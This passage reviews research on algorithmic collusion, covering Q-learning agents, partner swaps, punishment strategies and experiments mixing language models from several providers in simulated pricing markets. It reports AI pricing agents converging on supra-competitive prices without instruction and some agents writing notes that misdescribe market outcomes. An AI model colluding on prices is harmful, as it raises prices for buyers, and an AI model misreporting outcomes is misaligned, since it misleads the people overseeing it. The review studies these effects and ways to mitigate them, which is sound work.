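Why agents that cannot observe their rivals learn to charge high prices is still puzzling. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) offers evidence by changing partners during training instead of afterwards. Groups of four agents competed in pairs in the standard two-firm market. Agents either kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds or were randomly reassigned about every 50 rounds. Each agent included a small language model, but a simple Q-table effectively set the price.

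Keeping the same partner raised the collusion index by 0.27, averaged over training, and the difference was positive in all 20 paired comparisons. In the half of the runs where agents could not see their rival's prices, fixed partners also raised profits, and the gap was 0.52 at the end of training. Where agents could see those prices, the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero by the end. The experimenters planned the overall comparison in advance but not this breakdown, so the contrast between hidden and visible prices is less certain.

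One possible explanation is "spontaneous coupling", an idea from earlier work by Banchio and Mantegazza. When one agent happens to try a high price, its rival gains customers and earns more at its current price, so the rival's estimate of that price's value rises. If the same two agents keep meeting, their estimates can drift upward together without either one reacting to the other. Reshuffling breaks this link because each agent's profits then depend on several partners. Arslan and colleagues tested predictions from this account, and about half came out in the expected direction, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. In a further exploratory test with plain Q-learning agents, one permanent partner raised the index by 0.23, while about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05, a difference that could have been due to chance. If that pattern holds, experiments with one fixed pair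 will overstate how readily such agents reach high prices in markets where each learns from several rivals.

### Strategy or artefact

Calvano and colleagues accepted that high prices might only mean the agents had failed to learn to compete, in which case the problem would probably fade as software improved. They relied on the apparent punishment after a forced price cut to rule this out.

Den Boer and colleagues disputed that inference. They reduced the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, which leaves each agent with only 16 possible rules and each pair with 256 combinations. That is few enough to check them all. Only three combinations were ever in equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could do better by changing its rule, and in each of them both agents used the same rule:

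- Always charge the low price.
- Grim trigger, which charges the high price only if both firms did so in the previous period. A single cut therefore ends the high prices for good.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if the previous prices matched and the low price if they didn't.

The last two rules reward high prices and punish cuts. In 1,000 simulations, about 43 percent of the Q-learning pairs ended with one of these rules, about 4 percent ended at permanently low prices, and about 53 percent did not reach an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a large share of the high prices came from pairs without a stable system of punishment. Den Boer and colleagues do not claim that these percentages apply with 15 prices, where there are far too many possible combinations to check one by one.

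Their repeater and copier show why the forced price cut is weak evidence. When the repeater cuts its price, its profit rises from 0.338 to 0.368 for one period, drops to 0.223 in the next and then returns to 0.338. The cut loses money overall, and the low prices that follow look like punishment on a price chart, so the pair passes the test for punishment. But the repeater never punishes a price cut. If the copier charged the low price forever, the repeater would keep charging the high price, and the copier would earn 0.368 in every period instead of 0.338.

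A partner swap is an imperfect test of whether an agent has learned a strategy for sustaining high prices, because even agents with real punishment strategies can fail to sustain high prices together. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents return to the high price within two periods of a cut. If one of them meets a grim trigger agent instead, a single cut leaves the grim trigger agent at the low price forever, while its partner alternates between high and low. Eschenbaum and colleagues point out more generally that many different strategies can support high prices in a repeated game, so there is no reason for separate pairs to learn compatible ones.

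Success with a new partner doesn't prove that an agent has a strategy either, since agents that saw only their own prices succeeded by ignoring their partners. A swap can show whether high prices depend on a particular pairing, which matters for predicting market outcomes, but it can't show what kept the prices high. Arslan and colleagues found a drop when they gave their agents new opponents, but they caution that it could come from meeting any new opponent rather than from losing a particular partner.

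Scripted opponents give more direct evidence about strategy because the experimenter knows exactly how they will respond. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put each of their 2,048 agents in a market with a grim trigger opponent, starting at a high price that the opponent would have maintained indefinitely. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it and triggered permanently low prices. Across nine scripted opponents, the average price index was 0.155, and even an opponent that always charged the monopoly price raised it only to 0.22. The agents' tables were large enough to hold a better rule, since the experimenters wrote working punishment strategies into tables of the same size. So in this market there is only weak evidence that Q-learning produces a punishment strategy that carries over to new opponents. The agents do reach high prices, but these depend on how their partner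 behaves.

Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm would not want such an agent unless it also did well against other reasonable software. They paired Q-learning with Exp3, one of the algorithms in the round robin by Bichler and colleagues, and measured discounted profit from the first period onward on the usual scale from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning agents scored 0.49 each. When one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its Q-learning rival fell to 0.26. The levels of these scores are weak evidence about collusion, because random pricing from the same menu scores about 0.50, but the rise from 0.49 to 0.62 shows that a firm facing a Q-learning rival would gain by choosing Exp3 instead.

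### Agents that keep learning

Freezing the agents is a harsh test of whether collusion survives a change of partner if firms let their software keep learning after they install it. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let their agents update their tables in the new market, without random exploration, the collusion index still dropped at first but stayed above the competitive level. It had recovered much of the loss by the time the agents settled again. Even with unequal costs, each firm ended with 65 to 88 percent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion.

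Calvano and colleagues had already run a version of this test in their 2020 paper. They rematched trained agents, switched off exploration and left learning on. The average collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which they took as confirmation that coordination was almost entirely specific to the pair. The index then rose again fairly quickly. The agents finished learning in less than a tenth of the time they had originally needed, with somewhat lower profits, and turning exploration back on restored profits to their original level.

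Luo and colleagues, who treat the choice of starting policy and learning rate as a strategic decision, cite such tests for the finding that collusion can return after roughly 40,000 rounds. The 2020 paper does not state that number when it discusses the test, but its graph of the recovery ends at 40,000 periods, which is probably where the number comes from. The number is best read as a rough upper end for the recovery time in one simulated market, not as a measured recovery time.

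If prices change once a minute, 40,000 periods take about four weeks, but they take four and a half years at one change an hour and more than a century at one a day. The two research groups therefore largely agree on what happens but interpret it differently. Eschenbaum and colleagues consider relearning too slow to be practical in most markets, while Calvano and colleagues concluded that earlier training "may not be completely useless after all".

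Den Boer and colleagues agree with the sceptics. At the original experiment's discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 percent of the total value to the firm, so a recovery that takes tens of thousands of periods is worth almost nothing. This objection is weaker for firms that change prices every few minutes, because nobody discounts profits by 5 percent over so short a time. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the same calculation gives a horizon of about 84,500 periods, which is long enough to include the recovery. Den Boer and colleagues also point out that simulated training cannot teach an agent about real customers, whose demand the firm doesn't know in advance, so an agent in a real market would have to learn about its buyers and its rival at the same time.

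The recovery tests also assume that both firms keep the same software until the recovery is complete. If either firm installs a new version before then, the pair has to start adapting again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that regulators could use this by looking for ways to disturb settled pairings. But they acknowledge that the frozen tests establish only that a new pairing destroys coordination at first, and that agents that keep learning can rebuild it.

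Frick found that deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network, reached collusive prices faster than Q-learning in some of his runs. If this speedup proved reliable, firms might not need to train their agents in advance, and results from frozen agents would matter less.

Recent studies of deep reinforcement learning have mostly kept training partners together. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) reports on 100 pairs of agents, each trained with its own seed, and observes every agent only with its training partner. The stated reason is that real firms also learn while they compete. This is reasonable for software that learns entirely in the market, but not for software that is trained beforehand. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares several algorithms but leaves mixtures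 of them to future work. Both studies already had trained agents, so swapping partners would have taken little extra work.

The results for Q-tables may not carry over to neural networks. A Q-table learns a separate response to every pair of prices, whereas a neural network generalizes from the prices it has seen to similar ones, which could make separately trained agents respond more alike. Generalization might not be enough, since the neural networks that Lanctot and colleagues swapped in 2017 still overfitted to their partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that their swap test would work on neural networks without modification, but they ran it only on Q-tables.

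## Markets that mix language models from different providers

Firms that use language models don't have to train their own pricing agents, because the provider has already trained the model. If two competitors buy from different providers, their agents have never learned together, so their first interaction resembles a partner swap. But a language model can use the recent prices in its prompt to adapt to a new rival within a few periods, while Q-learning agents need thousands.

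Lee mixed models from four providers in one market and describes the experiment as the first systematic one of its kind with more than two firms.

### Eleven ways to fill four places

Lee took the cheapest model from each provider: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI and DeepSeek Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lee calls them Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, although each provider also sells stronger models under these names. Lee switched off their reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers) or set it to the lowest level available.

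The models played the four-firm version of the standard pricing game, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Before each decision, an agent saw all four firms' prices for the last 20 periods, its own sales and profits, and a short plan and insight it had written the period before. Its instructions were a shortened version of the profit-focused prompt that Fish and colleagues used. The agents could again communicate only through their prices.

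In four of the eleven markets, all four firms ran the same model. In six, two firms ran one model and two ran another. In the last, each firm ran a different model. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 periods and scored the last 50 periods. Four models can fill four places in 35 ways, so 24 combinations remain untested, including every market with three firms on one model.

| Market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit | Runs far above monopoly price | Runs that settled |
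|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 4 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemini with Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Gemini with DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemini with GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude with DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude with GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
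| GPT with DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

A run counts as near the monopoly profit if its collusion index is at least 0.6, and as far above the monopoly price if its average price exceeds it by more than 0.30. A run counts as settled if at most five of the last 50 periods contain a price change larger than half a cent.

The four homogeneous markets differed greatly, although only the model changed. Claude agents agreed on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 periods and stayed there. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half ended between 1.6 and 2.2. DeepSeek agents described the outcome as tacit collusion in both cases, so their notes are poor evidence of what happened in the market.

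Most Gemini runs ended near the monopoly profit, but four ended far above the monopoly price. Lee reports that these four stayed at their opening price of 3.00, and that the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium while earning less than half the competitive profit. But some of the four must have settled at a lower price. If all four had stayed at 3.00, they would each score −0.40, and the other 16 runs would need almost exactly the monopoly profit to bring the average up to 0.72. That doesn't fit the reported median of 0.87.

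The prices GPT set never settled. They drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 runs and fell below cost in two. The average price was above the monopoly level, so the index of −0.15 does not indicate competition.

### Mixing effects in profits and in prices

Lee expected mixed markets to be less collusive. The average index was lower in mixed markets (0.31) than in homogeneous ones (0.40), but chance could easily explain a gap of that size (p = 0.38).

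Although the overall difference is small, mixing models raised the score in some markets and lowered it in others. Gemini scored 0.72 in its homogeneous market and DeepSeek scored 0.24 in its own, for an average of 0.48. Together they scored 0.73, a mixing effect of +0.25. The market with all four models scored 0.02, compared with an average of 0.40 for their homogeneous markets, a mixing effect of −0.38.

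| Mixed market | Index, members' average | Index, actual | Mixing effect | Price, members' average | Price, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | +0.25 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Gemini with Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | +0.16 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
| Gemini with GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 | 2.46 | 2.06 |
| GPT with DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 | 2.07 | 1.55 |
| Claude with DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 1.71 | 1.56 |
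| Claude with GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.36 | 2.27 | 1.55 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 2.08 | 1.41 |

Lee concludes that mixed markets containing Gemini are more collusive than their members' homogeneous markets. This is true of profits but not of prices. In all seven mixed markets, the average price was lower than the average across the members' homogeneous markets, though only slightly for Gemini with Claude and Gemini with DeepSeek.

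Profits and prices can move in opposite directions because homogeneous Gemini markets sometimes get stuck above the monopoly price. A partner that lowers the price from that level helps both firms and buyers. Lee's estimates of consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay, fit this account. In six of the seven mixed markets, buyers did better than they did on average in the members' homogeneous markets. They did about equally well in the seventh, Gemini with Claude.

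GPT accounts for most of the price difference, because its homogeneous market had the highest prices. Without the markets that contain GPT, the average price is 1.82 in mixed markets and 1.90 in homogeneous ones. Lee tested whether the effects of mixing were significant only for the profit-based index, so it is unclear how much of the price difference is due to chance.

Comparing a mixed market with an average can also hide what happens to particular buyers. If all four sellers use DeepSeek and two of them switch to Gemini, the average price rises from 1.51 to 1.82.

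### A high opening price and an early stop

In the first period the agents have no history, so the opening price depends on the model alone. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 every time and Claude at exactly 2.50. Both prices are above the monopoly level, so a market that contains either model usually begins with a fall in prices. The market's final price depends on how long the agents keep adjusting:

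| Model | Average opening price | Periods with a price change, 2–30 | Periods with a price change, 31–200 | Undercuts answered with a cut, 2–30 | Undercuts answered with a cut, 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 50% | 8% | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 77% | 27% | 63% | 31% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 27% | 3% | 54% | 18% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 40% | 23% | 23% | 30% |

The last two columns show how often a firm cut its price in the period after a rival newly undercut it by at least a cent.

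Gemini and Claude adjusted their prices often in the first 30 periods and then nearly stopped, so the market stayed close to the price it had reached. Gemini's prices started highest and stopped falling while they were still high. Markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek usually settled at a high price too. In markets that paired Claude with DeepSeek, prices started lower, and DeepSeek's frequent cuts brought them down further before Claude stopped reacting.

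The opening price can't fully explain the final price. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, but its homogeneous markets ended at 1.51 and Claude's at 1.91, presumably because DeepSeek kept cutting its price for longer. The market with all four models had the lowest final price of the eleven, even though one of its firms ran Gemini. Lee attributes this to the three rivals that opened lower, one of which never stopped changing its price. That is plausible, but Lee did not vary the opening prices experimentally. Forcing Gemini firms to open at 2.00, for example, would show whether the opening price determines where the market settles.

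Undercutting these high prices also rarely drew retaliation. After period 30, when a firm undercut a Gemini or Claude rival, the rival cut its price in the next period only about one time in five. A reward-and-punishment strategy would need a more dependable response, so the agents' reluctance to change a settled price probably did more than retaliation to keep prices high.

### One model that keeps the market moving

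Lee found no sign that mixing Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek agents made it harder for markets to settle, even though agents from different providers might find each other hard to predict. Two-model markets settled in 50 of 60 runs, compared with 52 of 60 for single-model markets.

Markets with GPT settled in only 11 of 100 runs, compared with 102 of 120 for markets without it. When all four firms used Gemini, the market settled in 19 of 20 runs, but when GPT replaced Gemini in two of them, it settled only once. A single GPT firm may be enough to prevent most runs from settling, since the market with one firm for each of the four models settled in only five runs.

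According to Lee, the GPT agents' plans contained only a rule to stay near their rivals and adjust when the gap grew too large, with no profit calculations. Each small move by a GPT firm prompted its rivals to respond, which gave the GPT firm a reason to move again.

A market can be uncompetitive even if its prices never settle. Prices in the market pairing Gemini with GPT averaged 2.06, almost exactly the monopoly price, because some runs ended far above that level and others near the competitive price. A regulator that disrupted stable prices to protect buyers could produce a market like this one.

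The instability is also specific to one small model with minimal reasoning. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, two agents using GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, charged the highest allowed price in almost every period.

### The firm that leads earns less

Firms in a mixed market rarely shared the profit equally. When Gemini met DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives:

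| | Price | Units sold | Profit | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Gemini firm | 1.85 | 0.196 | 0.167 | 0.71 |
| Each DeepSeek firm | 1.79 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.97 |

A DeepSeek firm that charges six cents less than a Gemini firm gives up 7 percent of its margin but sells 27 percent more. The difference in profit equals about a quarter of what each firm could gain from perfect collusion. The experiment produced a similar gap, with an index of 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. The gap lasted because the Gemini firms rarely responded to it.

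Economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others follow at or just below it. Lee cites a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues in which a group of leading firms keeps the price up by selling less. Firms outside the group accept that price and sell as much as they like, so they earn more than the leaders. In Lee's markets, Gemini led without being instructed to, and its partners collected most of the benefit.

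Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. This order is consistent, unlike the results of the INFORMS contest, in which three programs beat one another in a circle. Some of the rankings are less certain than others. Claude and Gemini earned the same in 14 of their 20 runs, and Claude earned more in the other six. In the market with all four models, Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 against 0.12, although Lee writes that the same order appears there.

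In the market with all four models, GPT had the lowest average price (1.36) and by far the lowest profit, so a low price alone does not make a follower successful. Lee suggests that GPT timed its price changes poorly, often still charging more than a rival that had just cut its price and less than one that had just raised it.

This split can also occur between copies of the same model. When Fish and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4 different prompts, the copy that charged more also earned less. Bichler and colleagues saw a similar split between copies of one model that received market information in different forms, but only in single runs.

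Price leadership makes it harder for an authority to decide which firm is legally responsible. As Lee points out, the firm whose software raised the price gained the least from it, apart from the erratic GPT, and the firm that gained the most was a follower that may never have raised its price.

### How firm the numbers are

To test each mixing effect, Lee pooled the runs of a mixed market with those of its members' homogeneous markets, shuffled the labels 20,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data showed an effect as large as the real one. Three of the seven effects were significant at the 5 percent level: all four models (p = 0.017), Gemini with Claude (p = 0.035) and Gemini with DeepSeek (p = 0.049). After the standard correction for the added risk of false positives across seven tests, the smallest p-value was 0.117, so none remained significant.

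A second test, which compares the ranks of the runs, gives stronger evidence. Lee notes that the effect for all four models remains significant after correction on this test. By the p-values in the same table, the effect for Gemini with Claude does too. However, Lee treats the shuffling test as the main one, and its results suggest a pattern across markets but do not firmly establish any single effect.

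The experiment ran in two batches on consecutive days, and one result reversed between them. In the market that paired Gemini with GPT, the index rose from 0.05 on the first day to 0.65 on the second, which changed the mixing effect from −0.30 to +0.43. Lee therefore does not interpret the result for that market. The index for the all-DeepSeek market also rose, from 0.04 to 0.43. That change could be chance, but four of the seven mixing effects depend on the DeepSeek baseline. Lee could not rule out that a provider had altered its model overnight.

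Lee also tested every model with the same prompt and minimal reasoning. Another prompt could change both the ranking of the models and the effects of mixing them, although Lee calls collusion "a property of the model". In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) put copies of an older model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in the two-firm market with each of the two prompts that Fish and colleagues had written. With the profit-focused prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only 29 percent did with the prompt that mentions undercutting. The average price with the undercutting prompt was below the competitive level.

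Larger models might also behave differently. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a difference in model size alone does little to deter collusion, but this does not show how the strongest models from several providers would behave in the same market.

### Mixed providers in a quantity-setting game

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures of models in a market where two firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. Each firm can make one of two products more cheaply than its rival. The firms can compete in both products, or they can divide the market in a classic cartel arrangement, where each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

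The study mainly tested ways to prevent collusion. A simulated regulator that issued warnings and fines reduced the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8, while a written ban in the prompt had almost no effect. The evidence on mixing models comes from the 90 runs with neither measure. These runs covered all six pairings of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), including each model with a copy of itself, with 15 runs per pairing.

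The score runs from 0 to 4 and measures how far the firms have divided the market, compared with competitive equilibrium. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took the game from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. With that study's costs and demand, each firm in competitive equilibrium would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled at about 80 and 5 instead, which is uneven enough to score 4.

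A high score does not necessarily mean high prices. If each firm makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, total output of each product is 85 units, compared with about 73 under competition. In Lin and colleagues' market, the price would then be 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3. The score therefore can't be converted into a collusion index, and a market with the top score could be good for buyers.

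In the runs without a regulator or a ban, the average scores were:

| Pairing | Average score | Average of the two same-model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | |
| GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Grok-4 Fast with GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.07 |

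The mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the same-model pairs 2.98. Two of the three mixing effects are close to zero, and the third, for GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, is about +0.7. Because scores varied so much between runs, that effect is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence for the largest of three effects. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that mixing providers does not reliably disrupt collusion, and that models do not collude more readily with their own copies.

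### Why mixing providers is not a dependable safeguard

The two experiments used different models and different markets. One measured the profits of four firms that set prices, and the other measured how two firms that set quantities divided production. Yet in both, some mixtures contradict the idea that buying from different providers reliably prevents collusion.

The clearest counterexample is Gemini with Claude, which ended near the monopoly profit in 19 of 20 runs. It is unclear whether mixing made this market more collusive than markets with only Gemini or only Claude, but its profits were far above the competitive level. The quantity-setting game provides weaker support because its score does not measure prices, but the pairing with the highest average score, out of six, combined models from different providers.

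Some mixtures may still lower prices. With all four models, the average price was 1.41, and half of the runs ended near the competitive profit. This was the only market in Lee's experiment in which no firm faced a copy of its own model. In each two-model market, every firm had one copy among its three rivals. Removing the copies might have made high prices harder to sustain, but this market also contained the unstable GPT and only one Gemini firm. A three-firm market with one firm each on Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek would test whether prices still fall without GPT or copies.

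## Partners that differ in algorithm, objective, data or interface

Lee found that mixing models from different providers does not in itself reduce collusion. Such models differ in many ways at once, so this result does not show which differences matter. An experimenter can find out by starting with two identical agents and changing one attribute of one of them, such as how far ahead it plans or what information it receives.

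A full test needs a market with two original agents, a market with two altered agents, and a mixed market with one of each. The market with two altered agents is necessary for calculating the effect of mixing, because a low price in the mixed market could come from the altered agent itself rather than from the difference between the partners.

### Why patience and information should matter

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues used repeated-game theory to choose two agent attributes, patience and access to data. In their model, two sellers follow the grim trigger rule, so after a single price cut, both charge the competitive price permanently.

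Let $\pi^c$ be a seller's profit per period while both charge the high price, and $\pi^*$ its profit at the competitive price. A seller that cuts to the competitive price while its rival stays high earns $\pi^d$ for one period. With a discount factor of $\delta$, which is higher for a more patient seller, keeping the high price is worth $\pi^c/(1-\delta)$ and cutting it is worth $\pi^d + \delta\pi^*/(1-\delta)$. Keeping it pays only if

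$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^*}$$

In the standard two-firm market, with the monopoly price as the high price, the three profits are $\pi^c = 0.338$, $\pi^* = 0.223$ and $\pi^d = 0.368$. The threshold is 0.030 / 0.145, or about 0.21. If the seller can cut its price to the most profitable level, around 1.66, the threshold rises to about 0.39. The patient agents in the experiment had a $\delta$ of 0.95, far above either threshold, and the myopic agents had a $\delta$ of zero.

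Now suppose the rival notices a cut only with probability $\rho$. Punishment becomes less likely, and the condition changes to

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^c+\rho(\pi^c-\pi^*)}$$

If the rival never notices, the threshold is 1, which no seller can meet. But a seller with a $\delta$ of 0.95 would keep the high price even if its rival noticed only about 1.4 percent of cuts.

Taken literally, the theory predicts that in this market a patient agent paired with a myopic one will end at the competitive price, because collusion requires both to meet the threshold. It also predicts that poor data will make almost no difference unless an agent can barely observe its rival's behaviour. The experiment matched neither prediction exactly, but Keppo and colleagues use the model only to predict the direction of each effect.

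### One change at a time

Keppo and colleagues ran the standard two-firm market with an openly downloadable DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (32B). The prompt stated each agent's discount factor. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Each condition had ten runs.

The last column below gives the average price that two altered agents would have to charge for the mixing effect to be zero:

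| Pairing | Average price | Above competitive price | Break-even price for two altered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 22% | |
| Patient with myopic | 1.619 | 10% | 1.437 |
| Full data with own data only | 1.576 | 7% | 1.351 |
| Language model with frozen Q-learning | 1.506 | 2% | 1.211 |
| Language model with Q-learning that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% | 1.365 |
| 32B model with 14B model | 1.775 | 21% | 1.749 |

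Keppo and colleagues' results on patience don't support their conclusion that "diversity in strategic horizons itself disrupts coordination". Patience is the only attribute for which they report all three pairings, which here are two patient agents, two myopic agents, and one of each. Two myopic agents charged 1.472, about 0 percent above the competitive price. The two homogeneous markets therefore average 11 percent above it, and the mixed market reached 10 percent. The mixed market's price was about two cents below the homogeneous average, a gap of roughly twice the standard error. Its profit-based collusion index, calculated from the demand formula, was slightly above the homogeneous average, at 0.49 against 0.45. Replacing one patient agent with a myopic one removed about half of the price increase, and replacing both removed all of it.

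A repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave a different pattern. Over five runs per condition, prices were 57 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents, 29 percent below it with two myopic agents and 36 percent above it with one of each. The mixed pair therefore priced well above the midpoint of the two matched pairs, which is 14 percent above the competitive level.

The two patient GPT-5-mini agents had also overshot the monopoly price, charging 2.31. The mixed pair charged 2.00, which is much closer to it. If both firms in each market charged that market's average price, the collusion index would be 0.14 for the two patient agents and 0.96 for the mixed pair. The myopic baseline is also odd, because its agents charged 1.05, barely above the cost of 1.00. Either agent could have earned more immediately by raising its price, so they were not competent even at maximizing short-term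 profit.

### The missing comparison markets

Keppo and colleagues did not pair two agents that both lacked their rival's prices. The mixing effect for unequal data must still be negative unless such a pair would charge less than 1.35, which is well below the competitive price. Unequal data therefore probably lowered prices by more than the poorly informed agent's own tendency would explain, at least with the DeepSeek model.

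Unequal access to data lowered prices, but not in the way the theory predicts. The agent without price data still saw its own sales. If it charged the monopoly price and its rival cut to the competitive price, those sales would fall from 0.36 to 0.13 units, which would be hard to miss. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the less-informed agent stayed at a price of 1.60. The better-informed agent first tried a higher price, saw from its price data that its rival did not follow, and then settled on undercutting it at 1.55.

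The Q-learning results are harder to interpret. Two Q-learning agents that train together usually charge well above the competitive price, so the mixing effect looks strongly negative. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning agents cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But the Q-learning agent had trained with another partner, so the language model was also unfamiliar to it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen Q-learning agents from separate runs, prices were only about 4 percent above the competitive level, close to the 2 percent in Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairing. An unfamiliar partner may be enough to explain the low prices, whatever algorithm that partner uses.

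Training may also have contributed. With the exploration schedule Keppo and colleagues report, a Q-learning agent would try only about 250 random prices during training, while the table in the original 15-price experiment has 3,375 cells. They don't report the price the trained pairs reached, so it is unclear whether these agents had learned to charge high prices. Because the Q-learning markets never met the stopping rule, the figures for those markets are the lower of the two firms' final prices, which makes them look more competitive than the markets in the other rows.

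The effect of mixing model sizes is unclear because the experiment had no market with two 14B agents. If two such agents would have charged less than 1.75, pairing one with a 32B agent raised prices above the average of the homogeneous markets, and if they would have charged more, it lowered them. The experiment still shows that a smaller partner did not prevent high prices, though the mixed pair took 458 periods to meet the stopping rule, compared with 195 for two 32B agents. In the run described in detail, the 32B agent held its price fairly steady while the 14B agent experimented. Once the 14B agent had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the 32B agent undercut it by moving to 1.75. In Lee's markets the firm that kept the price up earned less, but here the larger model first steadied the market and then took the better position.

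The results for larger markets also have a baseline problem. With three, four and five patient agents, prices were 2.00, 1.63 and 1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare these prices with the two-firm competitive price of 1.47 and report increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent. But the competitive price falls as firms enter, to 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31. Measured against those prices, the increases are 46, 23 and 15 percent. Three agents charged exactly the three-firm monopoly price, and the price with four agents was as far above the competitive level as the price with two. Collusion weakened with five firms, but much less than it appears to from the reported 3 percent increase.

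An explicit instruction to avoid collusion had the largest effect, cutting the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04. Both firms' agents received the instruction in every test, so the experiment does not show what would happen if only one received it.

### What the agent sees

Two firms can use the same model but connect it to the market differently. Bichler and colleagues compared several such interfaces, mostly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their "raw-history" agent works like the agents of Fish and colleagues under the profit-focused prompt. It receives past prices, including its rival's, and sets one price per period. Their "summary" agent has a neutral prompt and receives a table of how much it sold and earned at each of its own prices, but not what its rival charged. Every 25 periods it assigns probabilities to 21 prices, which the software uses to draw a price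 each period.

Bichler and colleagues tested both the raw-history agent and the summary agent in the winner-takes-all market of their round robin of seven algorithms. Prices in that market range from 0.10, which equals cost, to a ceiling of 0.36. Two raw-history agents charged 0.32 on average over five runs, while two summary agents charged a competitive price of 0.11 over ten runs.

These agents differ in several attributes at once. To separate them, the experimenters returned to the standard two-firm market with differentiated products and changed the raw-history interface step by step, always for both firms. Each condition had five runs:

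| Interface used by both firms | Price index |
|---|---|
| Raw history, rival's price visible, one price per period | 0.97 |
| Same, but with odds over 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Same as the first row, but with the rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| Same as the first row, but with summarized history | 0.53 |
| Summarized history and hidden rival price | 0.31 |
| Summarized, hidden, odds over 21 prices, a decision every 50 periods | 0.14 |

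Prices stayed high when the agents assigned probabilities to prices instead of choosing a single price. They fell when the agents saw a summary of their history, which lowered the index in every run. Hiding the rival's price also lowered prices, but less consistently, with index values from about 0.25 to 0.93. Lack of memory probably doesn't explain the effect of summaries, because agents that saw only the last five periods in raw form, and chose from 21 prices, scored 1.13. A summary shows which prices have been profitable but largely removes the order of moves and replies, which an agent would need to learn how its rival reacts.

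The agents' notes fit this explanation. At least 96 percent of notes mentioned the rival's reactions, price wars or similar themes when agents had raw histories and visible prices, compared with at most 6 percent when they had summaries and hidden prices. Notes can mislead, as they did in Lee's markets, but Bichler and colleagues also reproduced the summary agent's behaviour without a language model. They used a simple rule that keeps most of its previous odds of choosing each price, favours prices that recently earned well and is cautious about raising its price. When the rule replaced the summary agent in 70 games, its final price differed from the agent's by 0.02 on average, a closer match than any other pricing rule they tried.

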